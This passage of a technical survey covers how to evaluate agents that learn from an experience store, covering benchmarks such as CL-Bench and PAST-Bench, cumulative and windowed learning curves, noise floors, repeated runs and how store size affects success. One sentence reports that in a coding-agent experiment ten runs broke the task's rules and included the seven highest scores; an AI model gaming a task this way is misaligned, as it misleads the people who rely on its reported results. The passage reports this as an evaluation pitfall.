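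Asawa and colleagues describe an agent in the sales stream that decided it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York, and forecast flat sales of about 230 a year. After its score slipped from 0.945 to 0.936, the agent decided that it had underestimated demand, and forecast a rise from 321 to 580 over five years. They call this a stability failure because the latest feedback outweighed everything the agent had seen of long-run demand.

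Their example of a plasticity failure comes from the fifteenth patient study. The agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups, but the study lacked the variables that defined 28 of them. Earlier studies had included those variables. The agent decided that these 28 groups belonged to another study, gave them all the same three figures, and scored 0.005. This could equally count as a stability failure, because the agent had the older evidence and didn't use it.

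### PAST-Bench

*PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests personal agents, which keep a user's preferences, files and routines from one session to the next. It has 204 episodes across 26 scenarios. Every episode starts with an empty conversation, so anything the agent remembers from earlier episodes has to come from its memory store. This rules out the plain-history method that did well on CL-Bench.

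The scenarios cover four abilities. In memory scenarios, the agent must recall a fact, such as a preference or an exception to a rule. In procedural scenarios, it must repeat a multi-step technical routine. In information-gathering scenarios, it must look up an answer that has been in the store from the start before it acts. In update scenarios, a new fact or rule replaces an old one, and the agent must use the new one without falling back on the old.

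Xue and colleagues run the episodes that test reuse with persistence on and with it off, keeping the prompt, tools, grader and random seed the same. When persistence is off, the agent can't use anything saved earlier in the scenario. Control episodes add irrelevant or outdated information, or remove what the agent should have stored, to check that it isn't succeeding through a shortcut.

Seven models ran the benchmark in Hermes, a personal-agent framework from Nous Research, and all of them gained from persistence. Each score below is an average over three runs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

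| Model | Persistence off | Persistence on | Overall gain | Memory | Procedures | Information gathering | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.75 | +0.24 | +0.37 | +0.19 | +0.07 | +0.34 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.52 | 0.71 | +0.20 | +0.23 | +0.09 | +0.11 | +0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.50 | 0.71 | +0.20 | +0.32 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.67 | +0.19 | +0.26 | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.28 |
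| Kimi K2.6 | 0.57 | 0.73 | +0.17 | +0.33 | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.50 | 0.67 | +0.17 | +0.33 | +0.12 | +0.06 | +0.18 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.53 | 0.66 | +0.13 | +0.26 | +0.05 | +0.09 | +0.12 |

GPT-5.4's gain of 0.24 is about half of its room for improvement, far more than any system achieved on CL-Bench. But many of these tasks depend on what the user said in an earlier session. No model can reliably guess a user's preferences, so a store that only records them will produce a gain. Procedural scenarios come closer to testing whether an agent learns how to do a job. The average gain across the seven models was 0.10 on those scenarios, compared with 0.30 on memory scenarios.

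Gains also depend on the framework. When running MiniMax-M2.7, the Hermes and nanobot frameworks each gained 0.13, while Agent-Zero lost 0.08. Xue and colleagues also checked the agents' logs and saved files for evidence that they had stored, found and used the right information. Hermes scored 0.64 on this check and nanobot 0.57, so the evidence that the gain came from using the store as intended is somewhat weaker for nanobot.

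Gain can rise even when the agent gets worse. One of several changes that Xue and colleagues tried in Hermes makes the agent consult its store before acting on anything that depends on past information. With this change alone, the score with persistence on fell from 0.66 to 0.55, but the gain rose from 0.13 to 0.17 because the score with persistence off fell further, from about 0.53 to 0.38. The full modified version, Hermes+, has a gain of 0.15 and the same score with persistence as the original. Xue and colleagues note that the difference in gain is smaller than the variation between runs. Updates improved more convincingly, since the score with persistence rose from 0.62 to 0.74 while the score without it stayed at about 0.50.

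PAST-Bench's scenarios are synthetic, and each one runs in isolation. A real assistant would have to find one user's preference among everything else it had stored over several months, which is probably harder.

### Newer models

Most of these results come from models that are no longer the strongest. In late November 2026, the public leaderboard for CL-Bench (Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*) still listed the same twelve systems. Its averages differ somewhat from the original averages, and plain history and Claude Code, both with Claude Sonnet 4.6, now tie for the highest gain at 24.1%. The streams are also short, at 12 to 120 tasks, and none of the systems learns by updating the model's weights.

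Snorkel AI reports that when Anthropic released its newer model Fable, it used CL-Bench to show that Fable outperformed Opus and Sonnet, but the CL-Bench leaderboard has no entry for Fable. According to monkfrom.earth's *Claude Fable 5*, a blog post about the announcement, the same memory helped Fable 5 three times as much as it helped Opus 4.8. Without the underlying scores, we can't tell whether those gains were large or small.

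Huang and Ma provide fuller results for two other models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3, on the six CL-Bench streams. Plain history had an average normalized gain of 17.6% with DeepSeek and 14.7% with MiniMax. ACE did much worse with DeepSeek (7.1%) but slightly better with MiniMax (15.9%), so the advantage of plain history seems to depend on the model. Their method, RIKA, did best with both, at 23.3% and 23.9%. It accepts directly observed facts at once, but keeps generalisations out of the prompt until later tasks have supported them.

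They also list results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, but on five of the six streams, the plain-history scores for these two models match those of Asawa and colleagues after rounding. These are probably the same runs, so they shouldn't count as a replication.

The research group Epoch AI tests learning with the board game Earthborne Rangers. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that no model got much better over ten games until Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2. By default, a model plays eight practice games and two scored games, and Epoch AI's headline result is the better of the two scores. That result reflects both what the model learned and how well it could already play. Epoch AI also measures how much a model gains over runs with learning removed, but since September 2026 it has analysed these comparisons internally instead of publishing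 them as interactive charts.

A newer model doesn't guarantee a gain. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026), a blog post, describes Continual-ARC, a stream of small grid puzzles that return after a while with new inputs. The old answer is then useless, but the rule behind it still works. Wrong submissions and requests for demonstrations use up a budget, so an agent that remembers the rule can solve the puzzle with less of it. Three agent frameworks running GPT-6 Luna saved almost none of this budget when they chose what to store. One of them, Hermes, loaded its skill files on nearly every return visit, but the files held only general advice.

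Storing the right rule isn't enough either. Lorica describes a framework that stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but picked only six memory entries before seeing each task. The model received the right rule in only 40 of the 154 cases where a puzzle came back and its rule was available. When the agents were instructed to keep one runnable program per puzzle, they achieved 17% to 62% of the budget savings possible through learning.

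## Drawing the curve and allowing for chance

An agent that improved steadily over a stream can have the same average gain as one that improved early and then got worse. To tell them apart, the tester has to plot results against the number of tasks processed, usually as a cumulative average, a moving window or a series of frozen-store tests. In a frozen-store test, the tester stops all writing to the store and runs the agent on a fixed set of tasks that it hasn't learned from.

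### Cumulative averages

A cumulative average covers every task so far, while a moving window covers only the latest ones. Suppose an agent solves half of its first 50 tasks, 70% of the next 50 and half of the last 50:

| After task | Cumulative average | Window of 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 150 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

By task 150 the agent has lost all of its improvement. The window falls by 20 points, but the cumulative average falls by only three and still stands above its starting level. If Cₜ is the cumulative average after task t and xₜ is the result of that task, then

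Cₜ = Cₜ₋₁ + (xₜ − Cₜ₋₁)/t

so each new task moves the average less than the one before. The curve rises whenever recent results are better than the average so far, even if the agent is getting worse. Success rates of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.7 over three equal blocks give cumulative averages of 0.40, 0.60 and 0.63, a curve that never falls.

Cumulative curves are common in published work. *HyperSkill* (2026) uses them to argue that its skill memory keeps improving with experience. Its curve on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants, climbs from the early tasks to the last, while a rival method's curve on another benchmark peaks early, then stagnates or dips before recovering. When a curve keeps climbing, later tasks went better than earlier ones, though they may have been easier. An early peak means very little, because after ten tasks chance typically moves the average by about 15 points.

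A reader can undo the averaging, because the success rate between tasks m and n is (nCₙ − mCₘ)/(n − m). For the last block of the first example, that is (150 × 0.567 − 100 × 0.60)/50, or 0.50.

A cumulative average needs no extra runs and is the right plot for comparing how much work two agents got done over the same stream, but it is a poor way to check whether an agent is still improving.

### Moving windows

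A moving window is also free, and it shows recent changes much better, but it is noisy. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is √(p(1 − p)/w) for a success rate p and a window of w tasks. At a success rate of 60%, a window of 50 tasks has a standard error of 6.9 points. Comparing two windows adds their errors together. For the fall from 0.7 to 0.5, the standard error is

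√(0.7 × 0.3/50 + 0.5 × 0.5/50) = 0.096

or 9.6 points. The 95% interval around the 20-point fall is therefore about ±19 points, so even this large decline only just stands out from chance. It wouldn't stand out at all if the tester had looked through many windows and picked the highest one for comparison.

*OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) shows how noisy a score on 50 tasks can be. Two evaluations of the same trained model differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks, but by about 11 points on one with only 50 tasks. Widening the window from 50 tasks to 200 would halve the standard error, but a sudden drop would then take 200 tasks to show in full.

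Windows can also hide real breaks in the curve. *Improving Accuracy and Temporal Resolution of Learning Curve Estimation* analysed the responses of 20 subjects who learned over several sessions. A window that ran across the session borders produced a smooth, S-shaped curve that hid the jumps between sessions. A learning agent has similar breaks when someone cleans up its store, replaces the model or gives it a new kind of work. The tester should start a new window at each break.

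### Frozen-store tests

For a frozen-store curve, the tester sets aside some tasks for testing and copies the store at several checkpoints, such as after 0, 50, 100 and 150 tasks. The agent attempts all the test tasks with each copy. The copy from task 0 is empty, so it shows how the agent performs without memory. Every point on the curve uses the same test tasks, so changes in difficulty can't affect the curve's shape. The tester can also repeat each test and run its tasks in parallel.

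The drawback is cost. Testing four checkpoints on 100 tasks, three times each, takes 1,200 attempts, eight times as many as the 150-task stream. At the $4.04 per task that Yan and colleagues paid for Gemini, this would cost about $4,850. Testing only the first and last stores would halve the cost and still measure the overall improvement, but it would miss a rise followed by a fall.

Testing with a frozen store also doesn't measure how quickly an agent adapts to something new, and the result depends on how closely the test tasks resemble the work that filled the store. *Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared its own memory system, Hippocam, with ACE on simulated science experiments, using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. ACE did better than Hippocam when the agents had first practised on other science tasks (91.9% against 81.9%), but Hippocam did better when the agents had a frozen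 store filled with lessons from household tasks (78.9% against 62.7%).

A fixed test set can also go out of date. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. On flights from the following year, the improved programs kept only a third of their advantage over the original. Testers of a deployed agent should occasionally add recent tasks and rerun an old copy of the store on them so that the curve stays comparable.

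### The noise floor

Two runs of the same agent on the same tasks rarely produce the same results. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two attempts by Qwen3-32B to add a feature to Django, a web framework. Both used temperature 0, which is meant to remove randomness from the model's choice of words. The model's reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one attempt continued with a plan to "search for" a piece of code, and the other with a plan to "check" the source. The first attempt looked in a single file and inserted its change in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

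Bjarnason and colleagues ran twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. For each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't make the scores more stable, and it lowered one model's average from 31.4% to 20.4%. A test should therefore use the temperature the agent will use in deployment.

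The noise floor is the size of difference that identical runs produce by chance. A tester can estimate it from two runs by counting the tasks whose outcome changed. In the AppWorld experiments of Jayaram and colleagues, about 32 of 168 tasks did so between identical runs. Each changed task either adds one success to the second run or takes one away. If both directions are equally likely and the tasks change independently, each contributes 1 to the variance of the difference, and the unchanged tasks contribute nothing. This gives:

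standard error = √32 ≈ 5.7 tasks, or 5.7/168 ≈ 3.4 points

95% interval ≈ ±1.96 × 3.4 ≈ ±6.6 points, or about ±11 tasks

Jayaram and colleagues treat differences of fewer than about five tasks as noise. That threshold is too low for single runs, because five tasks is slightly less than one standard error. By this calculation, two identical runs would differ by at least that much about 38% of the time.

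The estimate fits the results from SWE-bench Verified reasonably well. A standard error of 3.4 points for a difference implies a standard deviation of 2.4 points for each run. With SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks instead of 168, this shrinks to 1.4 points. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points.

The same count works for comparing a run with the store to a memoryless run. Suppose the store turns 22 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures. The net gain is 12 tasks, or 7.1 points, and with 32 changed tasks the standard error is again about 3.4 points. The gain is just over two standard errors, so it is probably real. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a more general formula that also works for partial scores. If dᵢ is the difference between the two scores on task i, d̄ is the average difference and n is the number of tasks,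 then

standard error = √(Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)))

If a language model grades the work, some of the noise comes from the grader. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools and images, measured the grader's noise separately. Scores from full repeat runs with GPT-5.4 had a standard deviation of 1.21 points. When the grader scored the same recorded attempts three times, the standard deviation was still 0.95 points. Three repeats give only a rough estimate, but regrading old attempts takes little effort and is worth doing.

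### When tasks are not independent

The calculation assumes that task outcomes are independent, but AppWorld's 168 test tasks consist of three variants of each of 56 scenarios. If all three variants always changed together, the standard error would be √3 times as large, or 5.8 points. The real figure is probably lower, since Jayaram and colleagues saw variants of one scenario change in opposite directions. For grouped tasks, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add up the differences within each group and then square each total. On one reading test with several questions per passage, clustering tripled the standard error.

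Learning creates a stronger dependence, because a bad lesson from an early task can affect every later one. In an extreme case from Yan and colleagues, GPT-5.4 with A-Mem scored between 12% and 84% on Tau2 across three task orders. With 50 independent tasks and a success rate of 50%, the scores should have a standard deviation of about 7 points. The actual standard deviation was 36 points, about what two independent tasks would produce. For most of GPT-5.4's other combinations of method and benchmark, it was below 10 points. A tester can't know in advance how much the scores will vary, so it is safest to treat each complete stream as a single observation.

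### Repeated runs and several orders

Averaging repeated runs reduces the noise by the square root of their number. With AppWorld's noise floor, the error in the gain would shrink as follows:

| Runs with the store and without it | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of each | 3.4 | ±6.6 |
| 3 of each | 1.9 | ±3.8 |
| 5 of each | 1.5 | ±3.0 |
| 10 of each | 1.1 | ±2.1 |

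A tester can estimate the number of runs each agent needs as n ≈ 16(σ/δ)², where σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36.

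Three runs are often too few. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on the flight-delay task. When they compared averages of three runs, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that telling the agents apart would take 39 to 113 runs of each. Their experiment used a single task, so the exact numbers don't apply to a long stream.

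Repeats reduce only the noise from the agent's varying behaviour. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this from data noise, which arises because the test uses only a sample of possible tasks. A frozen-store curve uses the same tasks at every checkpoint, so its fluctuations don't show data noise. When two models attempt the same tasks, data noise is usually smaller than the noise from varying behaviour. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable if the comparison ignores which problems each one solved. Comparing the results problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

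For a learning agent, each repeat should restart the whole stream with an empty store. Rerunning only the test tasks with the same final store measures how reliably the agent uses that store, but not how good a store it would build next time. Each full repeat yields one average gain, and the standard error of their mean is the standard deviation of these gains divided by the square root of the number of repeats.

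With few streams, the usual multiplier of 1.96 standard errors is too small for a 95% interval. It should be 4.3 for three streams, 2.8 for five and 2.3 for ten. GPT-5.4's three Tau2 scores average 50%, but their 95% interval is about ±90 points, so we learn practically nothing from them about the true average.

Running a new order is usually more informative than repeating an old one. Suppose results vary by 6 points between orders and by 3 points between repeats of one order, and the budget allows six streams. Six different orders give a standard error of 2.7 points, while two orders with three repeats each give 4.4. Measuring chance still requires repeating one order.

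*The Past Is Prologue* (2026) builds a store under each of five shuffled orders, freezes and tests each final store, and draws error bars across the orders. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) plots scores on a fixed set of hidden tests for eight streams. It calculates its intervals by repeatedly drawing whole streams at random, with replacement, and averaging their scores. Drawing individual tasks instead would treat the tasks within a stream as independent and could make the intervals much too narrow.

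### The shape of the curve

Learning curves are often drawn from one of three families. In a power law, improvement slows but never quite stops. In an exponential approach, success closes a fixed share of its remaining distance to a ceiling with every task. In a step, success jumps from one level to another, perhaps because the agent stored one decisive lesson. Here are three curves that start at 50%:

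power law: 1 − 0.5(1 + t/20)^(−0.3)

exponential: 0.75 − 0.25e^(−t/50)

step: 0.50 up to task 30, then 0.71

| Task | Power law | Exponential | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 150 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Between tasks 50 and 150, the curves stay within about five percentage points of each other, which is less than the standard error of a 50-task window. A tester with 150 results could fit any of them. But by task 1,000, the agent fails on 15% of its tasks under the power law and 29% under the step.

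Even a better fit wouldn't make extrapolation safe, because the formulas assume that the work and the way the agent manages its store stay the same. No one could have predicted the collapse of Dynamic Cheatsheet's memory at step 61 from a smooth curve through the first 60 steps.

Doubling the length of a stream can change the ranking of methods. Zeng and colleagues tested seven memory systems on 150 diagnosis questions and 150 questions about choosing the right software function. Hippocam averaged 81.7% and the next-best system, Letta, averaged 81.3%, a difference of one question in 300. They then extended each stream to 300 tasks for its three leading systems, and Hippocam overtook Letta on the software questions. The longer test could not show whether a system that learned slowly at first would catch up, because it included only the early leaders.

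### Smooth averages of sudden changes

An average curve can be smooth even if no single agent improves smoothly. Suppose ten agents each jump from a success rate of 0.3 to 0.8, the first after 10 tasks, the second after 20 and so on. Their average climbs steadily from 0.3 to 0.8 over 100 tasks. After 50 tasks, the average is 0.55, although no agent ever has that success rate.

Gallistel and colleagues (2004) found this pattern in animal learning. Most animals changed abruptly, but at different times, so the group average rose gradually. According to *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, the psychologist William Estes had already pointed out that countless sets of individual curves can produce the same average. *Neurocomputational modeling of rule abstraction and memorization during probabilistic stimulus-reward learning* reports a clear case in people. The average curves for two tasks were nearly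 identical, but in one task participants guessed for many trials and then suddenly solved it, while in the other they improved gradually as they memorised the material.

An average over several agents or task orders can mislead in the same way. An average gain of 10 points may mean that every agent improved by 10, or that half improved by 20 and the rest not at all. The difference matters to an operator who will deploy only one agent. Plots should therefore show every run as a thin line behind the average.

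Averaging can hide sudden changes within a single agent too. An expense assistant's success on claims with unsupported receipts may jump as soon as it learns to convert them. But if it learns about currencies, duplicate claims and missing signatures at other times, its overall success rate will rise gradually. Separate curves for each kind of task can reveal the jumps if there are enough tasks of each kind.

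Every noisy curve has a biggest jump, which may be due to chance. To check a suspected jump, the tester can run frozen-store tests with copies of the store from just before and just after it, on tasks that weren't used to find it. If the difference appears again, the items added between the two copies are the likely cause.

### What to report beside success

Success rates don't measure how much work an agent needed. A report should also give steps, tokens, cost and the size of the store, both for the whole stream and for its later part, when the store is fuller. Zeng and colleagues found that, in both of their extended streams, Hippocam was more accurate over the later 150 tasks than over the first 150, and cost about 10% less per task.

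Token counts are a poor measure of cost. In the runs of the *Continual Learning Exam* that allowed a second submission, Claude Sonnet 5 used about 1.01 billion tokens and Claude Opus 5 about 0.52 billion, but Sonnet's run cost $506 and Opus's cost $721. The cost also depends on how much input the provider can reuse from earlier calls, because reused input is billed at a discount. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated that the same job with the same model cost $0.08 per run in one scaffold and $1.86 in another, mostly for this reason. A memory that changes the beginning of the prompt after every task can lose much of this discount.

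The cost of each additional success is often more useful than the average cost. Feedback and second submissions raised Opus 5's total in the Continual Learning Exam from 253 to 286 levels, and its cost from $411 to $721. Levels in the first set of runs cost an average of $1.62 each, but the 33 additional levels cost about $9.40 each. For a memory system, the same calculation should include the tokens spent writing and tidying lessons.

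If a store makes an agent give up sooner, its average number of steps can fall without any improvement in its work. Comparing steps only on tasks that the agent solved both with and without the store avoids this problem. Reports should also count any runs that broke the task's rules. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's main experiment, only 10 of 312 runs did so, but those 10 included the seven highest scores.

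### Comparing methods on the same scaffold

A memory method's final score depends partly on the scaffold it runs in. On AppWorld with DeepSeek-V3.2, Jayaram and colleagues' system reached 89.3% and ACE reached 80.4%. But the two ran in scaffolds with different prompts, which scored 79.8% and 72.0% without memory. Memory therefore added 9.5 points for Jayaram and colleagues' system and 8.4 for ACE, a difference of about two tasks. Each gain has a standard error of roughly 3.4 points, so the standard error of the difference is about 4.8 points, and we can't tell from this experiment which method is better.

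Subtracting each scaffold's own baseline helps, but the comparison still isn't fair, because an agent that starts lower has more room to improve and the same change can help more in one scaffold than in another. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that switching to a larger model helped one agent more than twice as much as it helped the other two.

A better test runs every method in the same scaffold. *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), for example, gave each method the same task order, step limit, retrieval system and amount of space for memories in the prompt. The memoryless run should also use that scaffold, including any instructions about using memory, but with an empty memory store.

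### A reporting template

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Agent | Model and version, scaffold, temperature, learning method, step limit |
| Stream | Number and kinds of tasks, how often they recur, order, feedback the agent sees |
| Runs | Number of orders, repeats of each order and memoryless runs |
| Result | Scores with and without the store, gain, 95% interval calculated across streams |
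| Noise floor | Tasks that changed outcome between identical runs, and any noise from the grader |
| Curve | Windowed gain with the window's width, frozen-store results at the start and end, every run as a separate line |
| Effort | Steps, tokens and cost per task, with and without the store, including the cost of writing lessons |
| Store | Number of items and tokens at each checkpoint, and the dates of any clean-up |
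| Exceptions | Crashed runs, rule violations, and anything the tester changed after seeing results |

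## How success changes as the experience store grows

An agent's experience store can grow without the model seeing more of it, because the model sees only what the scaffold puts in its prompt. ReasoningBank adds up to three lessons to its store after every task, so the store can grow to about 560 lessons over WebArena's 187 shopping tasks. By default, the prompt includes only the lessons from the most similar past task, so the model sees at most three. ACE puts its whole store, which it calls a playbook, in the prompt, so each added lesson makes the prompt longer.

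With a larger store, retrieval can find entries closer to the current task. Showing the model more of the store gives it more advice, but some of that advice won't apply. If the store's size and the amount shown to the model grow together in an experiment, researchers can't separate their effects.

### More in the store, the same amount in the prompt

In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian, 2025), a GPT-4o-mini agent built up a store of examples by practising on three benchmarks: ALFWorld, which simulates household chores in text; InterCode-SQL, which involves querying databases; and Wordcraft, a game of combining elements to make new ones. Each environment determined whether an attempt had succeeded, and the scaffold stored only the complete trajectories of successful attempts. Before each decision, it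 gave the model the six most similar examples, or ten on Wordcraft, regardless of the store's size. The final scores come from separate test tasks.

| Benchmark | Practice tasks | Success at the start | Success with the full store |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 3,500 | 73% | 89% |
| InterCode-SQL | 800 | 75% | 79% |
| Wordcraft | 4,000 | 55% | 64% |

The agent had a little memory even at the start, because it was given a few examples written by people. Most of the improvement came from the first quarter of the practice tasks. On ALFWorld, the agent gained 11 points in the first 100 tasks, reaching 84%, and five more over the next 3,400, or about one point each time the number of tasks doubled.

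Sarukkai and colleagues attribute the flattening to the agent using each example less often as the store grows. If the scaffold shows the agent six examples for each decision, an average example appears in 6% of decisions when the store holds 100 examples and 0.2% when it holds 3,000. A new example helps only when it displaces a less useful one, and in a large store the displaced example is usually already a good match.

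Five stores built from the same tasks by the same procedure differed noticeably in quality, since an early success influences how the agent approaches later tasks and so which examples it collects. Sarukkai and colleagues used these differences to improve the stores in two ways. In the first, five agents each build a store, and whenever the number of attempted tasks doubles, a copy of the best store replaces the worst. In the second, each stored trajectory τ gets a quality score

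Q(τ) = Σ oᵢfᵢ(τ) / Σ fᵢ(τ)

where the sums run over the tasks that retrieved it, fᵢ(τ) is the number of times task i did so, and oᵢ is 1 if the agent succeeded on that task and 0 if it failed. The final store keeps only the highest-scoring solution to each practice task from all five stores. A trajectory could get a high score just because the tasks that retrieve it are easy, but choosing among solutions to the same practice task reduces this problem.

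Using both methods raised success on ALFWorld from 89% to 93% and on InterCode-SQL from 79% to 82%. On Wordcraft, the quality score alone did best, at 72% compared with 64%. Pooling five stores probably helps by itself, since together they contain solutions to more tasks. But the score does identify better examples, because stores of the highest-scoring solutions did better than stores of the lowest-scoring ones on ALFWorld and Wordcraft at every size. Practice takes five times as many model calls.

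GPT-4o scored 88% on ALFWorld with only the starting examples, so a stronger model could already do much of what GPT-4o-mini learned from its store. How much GPT-4o would have gained from a store of its own is unknown.

In *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026), agents reuse trajectories recorded by other agents. Their success rate on ALFWorld rose steadily as the store grew. On WebArena, it dipped when the store was half full, then reached 20.9% with the full store, compared with 18.2% without retrieval.

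Shen, Zha and colleagues (2026), in *Decocted Experience Improves Test-Time Inference in LLM Agents*, shrank an agent's experience store by grouping similar lessons and keeping one from each group. Lessons retrieved from larger stores matched the task more closely, but the agent did best with a store of intermediate size. They argue that the closest matches are often near-copies of one another, so a somewhat smaller store gives the model more varied advice.

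### More in the prompt, from the same store

Jayaram and colleagues at IBM instead kept the stored experience fixed and varied how much of it the model saw. They ran each model on AppWorld's training and development tasks and had it write one to three lessons about each of its trajectories. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 290 lessons from 147 trajectories, 228 of them from successes and 62 from failures.

The pipeline then groups similar lessons and merges two only if following one amounts to following the other. Each resulting guideline has a support count, the number of lessons behind it. The counts must add up to the original number of lessons, so no lesson can disappear. DeepSeek ended up with 191 guidelines, 144 of which each came from a single lesson. At test time, the scaffold shows the model either all the guidelines or a selection that combines a core of well-supported ones with others whose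 source tasks resemble the current task.

| Guidelines DeepSeek-V3.2 saw | Test tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 79.8% |
| 12 (a compressed set) | 82.7% |
| 19 | 83.9% |
| 47 | 85.7% |
| 191 | 89.3% |

Neighbouring rows differ by two to six of the 168 tasks, which could easily be chance, but the first and last rows differ by 16 tasks, nearly three standard errors. On AppWorld's harder test set of 417 tasks, the success rate rose from 60.4% to 72.9%. Every row draws on the same 147 trajectories, so although the table looks like a learning curve, it can't show how DeepSeek would do after 300 or 1,000 tasks.

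The other models responded differently:

| Model | Without memory | With all guidelines | Best result on the test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 95.2% (207) | 95.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.5% | not tested | 94.6% (12, compressed) |
| GLM-5 | 87.5% | 87.5% (72) | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8% | 89.3% (191) | 89.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 63.4% | 64.6% (87) | 64.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9% | 51.2% (199) | 55.4% (about 29, selected) |

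Only DeepSeek and gpt-oss-120b improved by clearly more than the noise floor. gpt-oss-120b did better with about 29 selected guidelines (an average of two runs) than with all 199. Jayaram and colleagues conclude that a weak model needs less memory than a strong one.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. AppWorld's noise floor implies a standard error of about 2.9 points for this comparison, so the gap of 4.2 points is 1.4 standard errors. gpt-oss also reached 54.8% with ACE's entire playbook in its prompt, which gives little reason to think that long advice overwhelms it. Since gpt-oss wrote its own guidelines, it may have done worse with all of them because many were poor, not because there were too many.

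The best results probably also overstate the method's benefit a little, because Jayaram and colleagues compared configurations on the test tasks, having used all the development tasks to mine lessons. They tried five configurations for DeepSeek and four for gpt-oss. Even if four configurations were equally good, the best of four single runs would overstate their true success rate by about 2.5 points on average. The results with all guidelines avoid this problem because they had decided to use all guidelines before any test run.

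Selection did reduce token use. gpt-oss used 116,000 tokens per task with 29 guidelines, 166,000 with all 199 and 777,000 with ACE. DeepSeek used 263,000 with all its guidelines and 634,000 with ACE. After adjusting for ACE's lower starting score on DeepSeek, its gain was about the same as the gain from the guidelines, so the difference in token use is more useful to an operator.

### Twelve tidy rules

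Jayaram and colleagues had first asked the model to merge its lessons into a small set of highly relevant rules. The twelve rules it produced read well but raised DeepSeek's score by only 2.9 points, compared with 9.5 for the full set of lessons. The researchers attribute the difference to the 144 one-off guidelines, which a summary tends to drop.

The result with 47 guidelines fits this explanation less well. Those 47 all have a support of two or more, so they include none of the one-off lessons, yet they produced 5.9 of the 9.5 points gained. They increased token use by only 27%, compared with 78% for the full set. The remaining 3.6 points amount to six tasks, or about one standard error. The twelve rules may have lost as much through vague wording as through leaving out rare lessons.

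A high support count doesn't make a guideline correct either. AppWorld's applications return long lists one page at a time, and many lessons had led to the guideline "loop until fewer than the page limit are returned". This works only if the agent knows the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20 items when the default was five, so it mistook the first five items for the last page and failed a task it had solved without memory.

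The IBM team rewrote the guideline by hand so that the agent sets a page limit itself and continues until a page is empty. The agent then solved the task again, and its success rate on hard tasks rose from 66.7% to 73.0%. The gain is only four tasks, but the mechanism is clear from the trajectory. Many episodes can lead to the same wrong lesson, and the pipeline cannot detect the error.

### Which tasks improved

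Jayaram and colleagues report the gains by difficulty as percentages. Converted into numbers of tasks, they look like this:

| Difficulty | Tasks | DeepSeek-V3.2, without and with memory | gpt-oss-120b, without and with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 57 | 53 → 54 | 38 → 47 |
| Medium | 48 | 39 → 47 | 17 → 27 |
| Hard | 63 | 42 → 49 | 12 → 20 |

DeepSeek had almost nothing left to gain on the easy tasks. Jayaram and colleagues conclude that capable models gain most on medium tasks and that weak models hit a ceiling on hard ones. But gpt-oss solved eight more hard tasks with memory, nearly as many as it gained at the other levels. The ceiling appears only when the agent must solve all three variants of a scenario. By that measure, gpt-oss went from solving one of the 21 hard scenarios to solving two, so it learned to solve some hard tasks but rarely did so reliably.

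Claude Opus 4.6 is an exception to the pattern. On the harder test set, it gained most on the easy tasks, where its success rate rose from 73.6% to 95.8%. Memory probably helps most on tasks that an agent can nearly do already, and the benchmark's difficulty labels only roughly indicate which tasks those are.

### In IBM's products

CUGA, IBM's multi-agent assistant, uses the same memory library. An initial test on 50 tasks found no significant effect, but the developers later discovered that a bug had kept the agent from writing anything new to its store. After they fixed it, CUGA with GPT-4.1 improved from 71.0% to 72.4% on AppWorld and from 51.7% to 55.8% on the retail tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Each gain is about two tasks per trial, well within noise.

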